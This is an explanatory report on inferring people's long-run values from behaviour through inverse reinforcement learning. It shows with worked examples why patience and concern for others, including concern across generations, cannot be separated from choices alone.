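# Inferring long-run human values from behaviour when patience and concern for others are mixed

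## What would it mean to infer someone's long-run values from behaviour?

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their purchases, savings and job choices. Around 2000, machine-learning researchers took up a version of the same problem, which they named inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL means inferring the reward function that explains an agent's observed behaviour. Much of the work on it concerns fairly short tasks, such as driving or robot movement. A person's long-run values, meaning what she wants for her own later life and for other people, are harder to infer because a single act, such as saving money, can serve either her own future or other people.

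### From rewards to choices and back

In an invented example, Marta rents a house with a bare garden, and a nursery is giving away apple saplings on one Saturday only. She can plant one that day or spend it at the lake. The tree would need no further work and would bear fruit three, four and five years later, after which her lease would end.

IRL describes such a case with a few standard terms. A state (s) consists of the features of the situation that affect what happens next, here a bare garden, a young tree or a tree in fruit. An action (a) is what Marta does in a state. The reward function (r) assigns each pair of state and action a number for how good it is for her at that moment. In this example, digging has a reward of −2, the day at the lake 1, each harvest 2 and everything else 0. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

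Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor (γ) is the weight on a reward one period later relative to the same reward now, so a reward t years off carries the weight γ^t. This is exponential discounting, and most IRL assumes it, although people may in fact discount hyperbolically, with weights of 1/(1+kt) that can reverse their preferences as time passes. The worth of planting is then a discounted sum:

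−2 + 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁵

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 1.95, which is more than the lake's 1. At γ = 0.8 it comes to only 0.50, so Marta should go swimming. The usual symbol for such a sum is Q(s,a), the total discounted reward a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on.

All of that runs forwards, from rewards to choices. Running it backwards takes a behavioural model, which is the assumed rule that turns an agent's reward function into its behaviour. The simplest such rule is that people always take the best action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. A common replacement is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but no action is ever ruled out:

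P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every available action a′, and β is a positive number that sets how closely choices follow Q. This formula is called a softmax. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the probability that Marta plants the tree is 72 percent. With β = 3 it is 95 percent, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches 50 percent.

Taking logarithms inverts the model. The log of the odds of planting equals β times the gap between Q(plant) and Q(lake). An observer who knows that β is 1, and who sees people like Marta plant 72 percent of the time, can conclude that planting is worth about 0.95 more to them than the lake. The observer can infer only this gap, not the two values, and the gap already combines digging, apples and patience.

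### The same formula in economics

Econometricians study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields started independently and arrived at the same softmax formula, which economists call the multinomial logit. The fields explain differently why behaviour looks random. Economists assume that a person always picks her best option, but that the observer cannot see part of her reward. Marta's back might hurt that morning, or a friend might be going to the lake. If these hidden parts follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, the choice probabilities are a softmax. Maximum-entropy IRL instead assumes that the person receives a small bonus for keeping her choices random.

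*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that these two models are equivalent. When the size of the private shocks matches that of the bonus, both models give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed states and actions, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour, however long the record.

Boltzmann rationality, as Skalse and Abate define it, is closely related to the other two models, but its Q assumes that the person will choose perfectly from the next period on. The "soft" Q of the other two models allows for the shocks or the bonus to continue. If next year offers two options worth 1 each, and β is 1, Skalse and Abate's calculation values next year at 1 and the soft one values it at ln(e + e), or about 1.69. The calculations agree for Marta because she has only one real decision to make.

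The choice of interpretation still matters for anyone who wants to help her, because it affects how to advise the 28 percent who go to the lake. Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL, an early method that used the softmax, treats such choices as errors of optimisation, while dynamic discrete choice treats them as sensible responses to things the observer missed. A helpful adviser would talk these people out of going if the choice were an error, but would leave them alone if it were a sensible response.

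### Identifiability

Now suppose a second woman, Ines, loves digging and has no use for apples. Her rewards are 1.95 for digging, 1 for the lake and nothing for a harvest. Planting is worth 1.95 to her, as it is to Marta, so she also plants 72 percent of the time.

More data would not show whether the woman with the spade is Marta or Ines, because the two behave alike however many Saturdays we observe. It would only make the 72 percent estimate more precise. The standard error is about 4.5 percentage points with a hundred Saturdays and less than half a point with ten thousand.

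A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data only narrow it to a set of possibilities. Marta's and Ines's reward functions belong to one such set, and they differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward function that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in the given environment. Counting the unknowns shows that the problem is general. With three states and two actions, a policy contains three free numbers, one probability per state, while r contains six. Three equations cannot determine six unknowns, even if the observer knows γ and β in advance.

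One response is to add assumptions until a single answer remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes the full set of reward functions that remain possible under each assumption, without narrowing it further. It borrows this approach, and the term "partial identifiability", from econometrics.

### Predicting, imitating, and acting on someone's behalf

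How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Either woman's rewards will give the right forecast of how many saplings the nursery will give away next year on the same terms. Either would also work for building a machine that imitates her choices, though the builder might skip rewards altogether, since a program can learn to map states to actions without assuming that the actions were any good. Skalse and Abate make the general point that when IRL is used for imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the person's true ones, provided that they help the copying. They also prove that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward function is used only in the environment where it was learned.

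Much successful IRL falls in or near that safe zone. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It used them to recommend routes on much the same roads, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Recovering values so that a system can act on them in new situations takes more than matching past behaviour. Suppose both women get a machine that will plant the tree while they are away. Marta can now have both the lake and the apples, worth 4.95 to her, compared with 1.95 when she planted the tree herself. Ines, if sent to the lake, gets a value of 1 and loses the planting she enjoyed. Because the two women had behaved identically until then, a system that had inferred the wrong reward function would have had no evidence of its mistake.

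Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to move by imitation and failed completely when experimenters disabled two of its legs. By contrast, an agent trained with a method that separates the reward from the surroundings developed a new crawling gait. Rawat and Rust also warn that a self-driving car whose reward function mixes up preferences with city traffic may do well in the city but fail on country roads.

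The same warning applies to prediction once conditions change. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any evidence of what drivers would do under a low tax. Economists therefore had to estimate drivers' preferences before they could simulate the alternatives, and they concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off. Predictions made this way can still be accurate. Rawat and Rust cite models estimated on the control group of a field experiment that accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Some predictions also don't require the exact reward function, because they are the same for every reward function in the set. But that has to be checked case by case, and Marta and Ines show how it can fail.

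Ambitious value learning is the boldest plan for acting on inferred values. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, uses the term for learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, one that captures "what humans care about", and having an AI system maximise it. The utility function plays the same role as the reward function r, except that it may depend on whole histories. The plan is attractive because a copy of a person can at best match her, while a more capable system with her goals could achieve them better than she does. To do so, it would have to depart from her observed behaviour, and a wrong reward function that is harmless while the system reproduces that behaviour can then do harm.

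Shah grants the plan unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated world, with false memories of her life so far, and watch how she acts. This is a generous assumption, because a simulation that included the planting machine would immediately distinguish Marta from Ines.

Even so, in the discussion under the post, Shah calls ambitious value learning difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. He argues that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do. Boltzmann rationality is too simple a model because it treats every mistake as random noise, while someone who puts off the same task every evening is making a systematic mistake. A commenter worries that a person given different memories may become a different person with different values, in which case there would be no single utility function to infer from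 the simulated lives. Shah suggests starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories. He adds that if values do change that easily, any plan in which an AI maximises a utility function has the same problem.

### Why people help, and which reasons to keep

Marta wanted the apples for herself. When an act helps someone else, r has to include whatever motivates the helper. That could be any of several other-regarding motives, which are reasons for acting that concern other people's outcomes or opinions.

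*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) defines altruism as behaviour in which a person accepts a loss to help someone else. The standard measure is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to pass to another, who has no say. Across 616 such experiments, the average gift was 28.3 percent of the money, and the two most common choices were to give nothing and to give half. This definition is convenient in a laboratory, but it doesn't specify what the giver cares about, which is what IRL is meant to infer. An altruist in the stricter sense cares about the recipient's welfare. Her reward is her own welfare plus λ times the other person's, where λ is her altruism weight.

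Others give for the sake of giving. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, built this "warm glow" into a formal model of charity, and named social pressure, guilt and sympathy as other possible influences. A warm-glow donor, much like Ines, is rewarded by the act itself, while an altruistic donor, much like Marta, is rewarded by its results.

Reciprocity means returning favours and, often, injuries. Between people who will meet again, it may be no more than patient self-interest. But Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, point to experiments in which people repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous, one-off encounters, which is hard to explain as calculated self-interest. Reputation may also matter to donors, and EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, an entry in an online economics handbook, lists prestige and respect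 among their possible motives.

The mixture differs from person to person, and how it affects behaviour depends on who else is in the group. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, report that a few egoists can lead a large number of altruists to stop cooperating, and that in other settings a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate. An observer who inferred λ directly from cooperation rates could badly misestimate it in both cases.

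Altruism has the strongest claim to be included in an account of someone's long-run values. It is concern for an outcome, which a system can bring about on her behalf and which she may care about even if she never sees it. Warm glow, her pleasure in giving, is harder to delegate. If a machine makes the donation, the recipient gains just as much but the donor may feel nothing, and a system that pursued only the glow could send her money to a useless charity as long as she never found out. This seems to be a reason to exclude warm glow. But her pleasure in giving is part of her own good, just as her enjoyment of a day at the lake is, so anyone who excludes the first needs to explain why they include the second. Reciprocity includes both a wish to repay kindness, which seems worth carrying forward, and a wish to punish, which is perhaps less so.

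The clearest disagreement is over whether wanting a good reputation counts as a value. One commenter on Shah's post identifies with his considered life goals, not with wants such as the esteem of others, which an observer would infer from watching him in many environments. He admits that he cares about esteem in some sense, but he doesn't consider it one of his values, just as he wouldn't consider a cognitive bias one. Shah replies that considered goals aren't fixed either, because they may depend on which convincing moral arguments a person hears. The commenter hopes that what matters most to him would stay the same whatever order he heard the arguments in. His choices alone could not settle which wants should count as his values, because r, as IRL defines it, includes every motive behind a person's behaviour, even those he would rather not have.

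## Why can patience and concern for others produce the same behaviour?

Suppose an observer has somehow ruled out warm glow, reciprocity and reputation, so that a person helps others only because she cares about their welfare. If her help takes time to arrive, the observer still doesn't know her altruism weight λ or her discount factor γ. Lowering either one makes her willing to give up less for a distant benefit to someone else, so the same sacrifice fits many combinations of the two. A similar problem arises when people deal with each other repeatedly, because even a selfish person can gain later from helping a partner today.

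### A gift that arrives in twenty years

In an invented example, Petra can keep 10 units of money now or put them into a scheme that will give other people 40 units in 20 years. She is indifferent between the two. Assume for the moment that a unit does the same amount of good whoever receives it and whenever it arrives. A unit for others in 20 years then has a weight of λγ²⁰ in Petra's decision, and her indifference means that

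10 = 40 × λγ²⁰, so λγ²⁰ = 0.25

This is one equation with two unknowns. Petra might care about other people a quarter as much as she cares about herself and not discount the future at all (λ = 0.25, γ = 1). She could also care about them half as much and discount by about 3.4 percent a year (λ = 0.5, γ = 0.966), or equally and discount by about 6.7 percent a year (λ = 1, γ = 0.933). Every λ between 0.25 and 1 has a γ that fits. As with Marta and Ines, more data of the same kind would not show which pair is right.

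The three descriptions do imply different choices in other decisions. The table gives the amount that would just make up for the 10 units Petra loses today, depending on who receives it and when.

| λ | γ | To Petra in 20 years | To others now | To others in 20 years | To others in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 640 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10,240 |

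The last column comes from the weight λγ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.25 in the first row, 0.0156 in the second and 0.00098 in the third. At 20 years the three weights are equal, because a higher λ exactly offsets a lower γ. But λ multiplies the weight only once, however long the delay, while γ multiplies it every year, so nothing offsets the discounting over the next 80 years. That discounting leaves the first weight unchanged, divides the second by 16 and divides the third by 256.

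Real gifts involve more unknowns. Economists usually assume that an extra unit does less good for someone who already has more. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, writes that a long-run discount rate partly reflects concern for equity between generations, but also expectations about income growth and the returns on other investments. If Petra expects the recipients to be rich enough that a unit does them only half as much good, λγ²⁰ must be 0.5 to explain her choice.

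Doubt about whether a benefit will arrive can also look like impatience. Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Petra could have no pure time preference and still behave as in the second row if λ were 0.5 and she thought the scheme had a 3.4 percent chance of collapsing each year. It would then have an even chance of surviving to the twentieth year, which halves the value of the gift just as the discounting does.

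The formula λγ²⁰ also assumes that Petra's reward comes when the recipients benefit. In *Intertemporal Altruism*, Chopra, Falk and Graeber (2024) distinguish this "consequence-dated" reward from a "choice-dated" one, which comes when the person decides to give. Allowing for warm glow again would therefore add another explanation for Petra's giving. If she felt a reward of 0.25 for each unit at the moment of giving, γ would drop out of the calculation. However impatient she was about her own money, she would give as readily to a hundred-year scheme as to a twenty-year one (as in the first row).

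### Cooperation between people who will meet again

Patience can also lead a person who cares about nobody else to behave in ways that look generous. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his 1984 book on cooperation, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

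In a single round, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes two common readings of the game, one as showing how hard it is for rational, selfish people to cooperate for their common good, and the other as representing a choice between selfishness and altruism. Each reading suggests a different reason why someone might cooperate.

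Consider first a selfish player who expects to meet the same partner again and again, with no known last round. The partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the player defects and then defecting forever. If the player always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, and the discounted total is 3/(1−γ). If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

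3/(1−γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1−γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. If she defected, she would gain 2 now and lose 2 in every later round, and at γ = 0.5 those discounted losses add up to exactly 2. Since the game looks the same at the start of every round, a player who has no reason to defect now will have none later.

Next consider a player who ignores the future (γ = 0) but cares about her partner. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models such a player by adding a fraction λ of the partner's payoff to her own. When the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ to her and defecting is worth 5, because the partner then gets nothing. She cooperates if 3 + 3λ ≥ 5, or λ ≥ 2/3.

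With a grim-trigger partner, the selfish player and the altruist both cooperate in every round, and so does the partner. They would respond differently if the partner defected. The selfish player would defect from then on, because defecting would earn 1 and cooperating would earn 0. The altruist would value cooperating at 5λ and defecting at 1 + λ, so she would go on cooperating if λ were at least 1/4. She needs less altruism here than against a cooperator because she gives up only 1 to provide the partner with 4 more, rather than 2 to provide 3 more. But this partner never defects first, so the observer never sees either response.

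A player can also cooperate for a mixture of reasons without meeting either threshold. Take γ = 0.4 and λ = 0.2. Mutual cooperation is worth 3.6 a round to her, or 6.0 in total. Defection is worth 5 now and 1.2 a round afterwards, which comes to 5.8, so she cooperates. For λ below 1/4, the general condition is

λ ≥ (2 − 4γ)/(3 − γ)

and at γ = 0.4 this requires a λ of only about 0.15. Patience and altruism can stand in for each other here, as they do in Petra's gift. The observer learns even less than in Petra's case, though. Her indifference puts her on a particular curve of λ and γ, while steady cooperation only shows that a player is somewhere on or above one.

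Expectations make the inference harder still. Game theorists often replace the discount factor in repeated games with the probability that there will be another round, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "shadow of the future". The two are mathematically interchangeable, so if both are present, their product has to reach 0.5. A selfish player who sees a 60 percent chance of another round needs a γ of at least 0.83. Some writers have used the same idea to explain why people are more courteous in villages than in cities and leave better tips in local restaurants than in distant ones. So one diner may tip better than another because they expect to return, without being more patient or generous.

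Hashidate mainly argues that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other and how confident they are in those beliefs. With the payoffs used here, a player who ignores the future and thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q needs a λ of at least (1+q)/(4−q) to cooperate. This threshold rises from 0.25 when q = 0 to 0.43 when q = 0.5 and 0.67 when q = 1. A player with λ = 0.5 therefore cooperates if she thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner will cooperate, but defects if she is certain that her partner will. An observer who didn't know her beliefs could easily mistake a change in them for a change in her altruism.

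One way to separate the motives is to announce which round is the last. A selfish player then has no later payoffs to protect and defects in that round, while a player with λ above 2/3 still cooperates with a cooperator. Earlier rounds are harder to interpret. In theory, rational, selfish players who know the length of the game, and know all this about each other, should defect from the first round, because each can foresee the defection at the end. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones until the final few rounds. A second way to separate the motives is to measure generosity in a different game. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) did this in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* and found that generosity predicted cooperation only where self-interest did not already support cooperating.

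Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the discount factor themselves. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested self-interested agents built on large language models in a repeated donation game, with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. The experimenters could attribute the difference to patience because they had set the discount factor. Someone with only the record of donations could have mistaken the most patient agents for the most altruistic ones.

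### Varying the delay and the beneficiary separately

In Petra's case, one more question would be enough to find both λ and γ. The observer could ask how much she would want for herself in 20 years in return for giving up 10 units now. An answer of 10, 20 or 40 would show which row of the table applies to her. The observer could instead ask how much other people would have to receive today for her to give up the 10 units, and the corresponding answers would be 40, 20 and 10. Under the assumptions of the example, λ and γ are therefore identifiable from choices that vary the delay and the beneficiary separately.

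Using the question about Petra's own money also means assuming that she applies one discount function to everyone. Asking both questions tests this. Suppose she wants 20 units for herself in 20 years, and would accept 20 units for others today. Each answer implies a weight of 0.5, and their product, 0.25, matches the 40 units she wants for others in 20 years. If she wanted only 25 units for others in 20 years, the weight would be 0.4. She would then be discounting other people's next 20 years by a factor of 0.8 and her own by a factor of 0.5, so her savings would be a poor guide to how she discounts for others.

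Delaying both rewards by the same amount gives another test. If D(t) is the discount on anything that arrives after t years, Petra chooses between x units for herself and y units for others at that date by comparing D(t)x with λD(t)y. The discount cancels, so the delay should make no difference. In *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism*, Osiński and Karbowski (2017) asked 161 college students to choose between hypothetical sums for themselves and for someone else. Delaying the rewards made the students favour the other person more, and the effect grew with the social distance between them. The size of the effect may not carry over to real gifts, but a single discount function predicts no effect.

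Knowing how the two traits are related in the population helps only a little. Story, Kurth‐Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Social discounting of pain*, describe selfishness as a discount rate over social distance, by analogy with the discount rate over delay. They report that the two rates are correlated across people, so more patient people tend to be less selfish. On Petra's curve, by contrast, a higher λ always goes with a lower γ. An observer might therefore choose the middle row of the table, since the first describes a patient but rather selfish person and the third an impatient but very generous one. That is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but Petra could still be either of the unusual types.

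### The missing combinations

The observer cannot use the extra questions for a benefit 200 years away. Petra will be dead by then, so she cannot receive it herself. The people who will be alive then cannot receive anything now, because none of them has been born. She can pay for a seawall today, but they will benefit from it only once they exist. The observer can therefore only compare Petra now with others in 200 years, and cannot vary the date and the beneficiary separately.

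Let λₜ be her concern for the people who will be alive in t years. Her choices depend on the product

w(t) = λₜ × D(t)

Doubling λₜ and halving D(t) does not change any such choice, because their product w(t) stays the same. Unlimited data would identify w(t) for each t, but without further assumptions it would not narrow the possible values of either factor on its own.

An observer might try to estimate each factor from other choices. Suppose Petra's savings suggest a γ of 0.98 and her gifts to living strangers suggest a λ of 0.25. The predicted weight for strangers in 200 years is then 0.25 × 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.0044. Now suppose her actual choices imply a weight of 0.01. She might care more about those future people than about living strangers, with a λ of 0.57. Or she might discount other people's future slightly less than her own, with a γ of 0.984. Her discounting might also not be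 exponential. Even if the prediction had matched her choices, errors in the two estimates could have cancelled out.

Writers on climate policy disagree about how to divide this product. Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, argues that pure time preference always concerns a person's own consumption, so it is irrelevant to cutting greenhouse gases for later generations. He compares such cuts to foreign aid. On his view, D(t) is 1 for other people, and any decline in w(t) comes from weaker concern. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, similarly argues that people neglect future generations because they feel socially distant from them. He cites experiments in which people's preference for having good things sooner shrank or disappeared when they considered someone else's experiences. Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, holds that people can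 also be biased towards the near future on behalf of others, caring more about what happens to someone soon than about what happens to the same person much later.

The experiments Greene cites are evidence against applying Petra's personal discount rate to everyone. But extending their results to people who don't yet exist requires another assumption, which nobody can test by offering those people an earlier benefit.

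Greene also suggests looking at how concern changes over very long periods. He argues that Cleopatra would have felt about equally distant from someone living in 1522 and someone living 500 years later, in 2022. With a constant λ and a γ of 0.99, the later person would count about 150 times less than the earlier one. If people's choices gave both the same weight, that would fit Greene's account better but still not prove it, because concern that grew as the beneficiaries became more remote could hide a discount on time. That pattern seems odd, but ruling it out requires a view about what people plausibly care about, which their choices alone can't provide.

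There is also some doubt about how small w(t) is. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, a dissertation that includes studies of life-saving policies, reports that much of the earlier research concluded that people care far less about the welfare of future generations, but the dissertation's own studies raise doubts about that conclusion.

### When the split matters

We can predict more choices of the same kind without separating λ from γ. If a charity offers Petra another twenty-year scheme, she will accept under all three rows of the table if it returns more than four units for each one she gives up. Someone who knew only w(200) could predict her other choices about people 200 years from now. Two colleagues who have cooperated for years will probably go on doing so if nothing changes, whether from patience or affection.

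Predictions for longer delays do depend on the split. Suppose a scheme would turn Petra's 10 units into 1,000 units for people living 100 years from now. She would need 40 units if the first row described her, 640 if the second did, and 10,240 if the third did, so she would refuse only in the third case. These figures assume that she discounts exponentially over the whole century, and other discount functions that agree at 20 years would give different ones.

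The difference between patience and altruism also matters when circumstances change. If one of the two colleagues announces that she is leaving next week, a patient but selfish partner no longer has a reason to help her, while an altruistic one still does. A manager could encourage cooperation by keeping teams together for longer, which would give selfish people a reason to help each other but would have little effect on altruists who already do.

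The largest risk arises when a system tries to correct a person's impatience before acting for her. Suppose its designers regard pure time preference as a mistake, so they have it set γ to 1 and keep the λ it has inferred. Petra then gets the chance to give up 10 units so that others receive 15 in 20 years. She would refuse, since she wants them to receive 40. After the correction, the system values the gift at 3.75 if it has inferred the first row, 7.5 for the second and 15 for the third, so it makes the gift only in the third case. If the first row was in fact true, Petra was never impatient, and the system has given away 10 of her units for something worth 3.75 to her.

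With the twenty-year scheme, the designers could have avoided this by asking Petra about her own savings, provided that she discounts for others as she does for herself. That method is not available for people 200 years away. Suppose her choices give those people a weight of 0.01. If she is not impatient, correcting for impatience leaves the weight at 0.01. If she cares about them as much as about herself and discounts by about 2.3 percent a year, the correction raises it to 1. The designers would have to choose a figure within that hundredfold range on grounds other than her choices.

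## Can discounting itself be a form of concern for others?

Petra's patience and her concern for others were separate traits that affected the same choice. Some economists instead derive discounting from concern for others. On their account, a person values a later reward less because it goes to somebody else, who may be a descendant or her own future self, and the discount factor measures how much she cares about the recipient. If they are right, patience and altruism may be a single quantity that an observer cannot separate into two.

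### Families that behave like one long-lived person

The best-known model of this kind comes from a debate about public debt. In *Are government bonds net wealth?*, Barro (1974) considered whether people should feel richer for holding government bonds when someone, possibly their children, must later pay the taxes that service them. Parents who care enough about their children to leave them money can leave them more to cover those taxes, and the debt then doesn't change what each generation consumes.

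In such a model, each generation values its own consumption and the welfare of the next. Let r₀ be the reward a parent gets from her own consumption and W₁ her child's total welfare, so that the parent's welfare is

W₀ = r₀ + λW₁

The child's welfare has the same form, r₁ + λW₂, because the child cares about a child too. Substituting one generation after another gives

W₀ = r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + λ³r₃ + …

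A single person who lived forever and had a discount factor of λ would maximise the same sum. But the parent may have no pure time preference, and may discount her great-grandchildren's consumption only because her concern for them passes through her child and grandchild.

Longer delays helped to separate λ from γ in Petra's case, but they do not help in a family like this one, because λ multiplies the weight again with every generation. Suppose that generations are 30 years apart, that the parent also discounts by a factor of γ a year, and that her saving implies a weight of 0.4 on her child's welfare. Then λγ³⁰ = 0.4. She might have λ = 0.4 and γ = 1, or λ = 1 and γ = 0.970. Either way, the weight on the tenth generation is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. As with Petra, an estimate of γ from her own savings would separate the two only if she discounts her child's life at the same rate.

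### Caring about grandchildren directly

Most grandmothers don't care about their grandchildren only because their children do. In another own example, Olga puts a weight of 0.4 on the total welfare of her daughter Vera and 0.2 on that of Vera's son Ilya. Every later generation has the same preferences. Let w(n) again be the overall weight on a reward, this time one that goes to the nth generation after Olga. Vera's consumption matters to Olga only through Vera's welfare, so w(1) is 0.4. Ilya's matters in two ways, through Vera and directly:

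w(2) = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.36

For every later generation, w(n) = 0.4w(n−1) + 0.2w(n−2), and the weights start 1, 0.4, 0.36, 0.224, 0.162. The ratios of successive weights are 0.4, 0.9, 0.62 and 0.72. Under exponential discounting, these ratios would all be equal.

The uneven ratios make the family disagree. Suppose any generation can give up 1 unit of reward to provide 2 units for the next. Olga won't do this for Vera, because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1. She would like Vera to do it for Ilya, because 2 × 0.36 is more than 0.4. But Vera also gives the next generation a weight of 0.4, so she refuses. If Olga could write a binding plan for the family, Vera would want to undo it, even though their preferences have the same form and neither has made a mistake.

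*A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) proves that this is a general result. It calls altruism "pure" if it concerns other people's total welfare, including their own altruism, and "direct" if it extends to every later generation, not just the next. Anyone whose altruism is both pure and direct is biased towards the present generation, in that she is more reluctant to move consumption from herself to a later generation than from one later generation to another. The proof requires only that her welfare rises with that of each later generation, not that she has fixed weights that add up, as Olga's do.

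A second result is that if all generations share the same purely altruistic preferences, their plans are consistent over time only when each generation cares directly about its immediate successor and no one further on. Direct concern for just one more generation, like Olga's for Ilya, makes their plans inconsistent. Galperti and Strulovici conclude that we should expect altruistic generations to disagree about plans, and that consistency is the special case.

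Under further assumptions about how Olga ranks later generations, their theory also implies that she never values a descendant's consumption more than her own, however many descendants she cares about directly. One assumption is that if Vera is indifferent between two plans, removing her from the family line would not change how Olga ranks them for everyone after Vera.

### Where the present-bias formula came from

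The simplest case of the theory produces a formula that Phelps and Pollak had used half a century earlier, in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968). They studied how much a society saves when each generation favours itself over all later ones, and gave successive generations' consumption the weights 1, bγ, bγ² and so on. David Laibson and other economists later applied the same weights to one person's choices over time, which is why b is now usually called present bias.

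Galperti and Strulovici obtain these weights when direct concern for the welfare of the nth generation has the form vsⁿ. Here s sets how fast concern fades with distance, and v is a multiplier that they interpret as how vividly people imagine their descendants' lives. Then

b = v/(1+v) and γ = (1+v)s

With v = 1 and s = 0.4, for instance, the weights on later generations' welfare are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. The formulas give b = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, so the weights on those generations' consumption are 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. A larger v brings b closer to 1, so people who imagine later lives more vividly are less biased towards the present.

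Phelps and Pollak called exponential discounting (b = 1) "perfect" altruism, and anything below it imperfect. Galperti and Strulovici instead interpret exponential discounting as direct concern for only the next generation, and a value of b below 1 as direct concern for all future generations. Their interpretation is about which generations someone cares about directly, not how much consumption she would give up for them. Someone with b = 1 and γ = 0.8 would still sacrifice more for her grandchildren than someone with b = 0.5 and the same γ.

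All this assumes that Olga projects her own preferences onto her descendants. Millner (2016) shows that, in general, deriving exponential or present-biased discounting from pure altruism fails when people differ in how altruistic they are. An example constructed for this report shows how this could mislead an observer. Suppose Olga cares directly only about Vera, with a weight of 0.2, while Vera and everyone after her put a weight of 0.4 on their own child. Olga's weights on consumption are then 1, 0.2, 0.08 and 0.032, which fit b = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 exactly. Her present bias comes from expecting her descendants to be more generous than she is, and she has no direct concern for Ilya.

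The direction of the bias also depends on whom people care about. *Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) studies overlapping generations who care about their parents' welfare as well as their children's. These families have the opposite bias, towards the future, and growing impatience causes their preferences to reverse.

### From a discount function back to altruism

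The argument can also start from someone's discounting and work back to the altruism that would produce it. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, which they published in revised form in 2005, do this for a single person. They treat her at each date as a separate self with her own welfare, and ask how much weight the present self must put on the welfare of each later one. Call the weight on the self n periods ahead λₙ. It equals the overall weight on a reward at that date, minus the part that comes through the selves in between:

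λₙ = w(n) − [λ₁w(n−1) + λ₂w(n−2) + … + λₙ₋₁w(1)]

The formula recovers the weights we started with when we apply it to Olga's family. It gives 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2 for Ilya and 0.224 − 0.4 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0 for his children.

Now take someone with present bias, so that w(n) = bγⁿ. The next self's welfare gets a weight of bγ. The overall weight on a reward two periods ahead is bγ², of which b²γ² comes through the next self, leaving bγ²(1−b). This suggests the general pattern

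λₙ = bγⁿ(1−b)ⁿ⁻¹

To check the pattern, suppose it holds for every self before the nth. The indirect part, which comes through those selves, is then bγⁿ × b[1 + (1−b) + … + (1−b)ⁿ⁻²]. The series sums to [1 − (1−b)ⁿ⁻¹]/b, so the indirect part is bγⁿ[1 − (1−b)ⁿ⁻¹]. Subtracting this from bγⁿ leaves bγⁿ(1−b)ⁿ⁻¹, as required.

The table works this out for b = 0.7 and γ = 0.95 (own example).

| Periods ahead | Weight on the reward | Weight on that self's total welfare |
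|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.054 |

The weight on rewards hardly falls after the first period, while direct concern for later selves falls quickly. By the third period, direct concern accounts for only 9 percent of the weight on the reward, and the other 91 percent comes through the two selves in between. If b were 1, the current self would have no direct concern for any self beyond the next, as in Barro's families.

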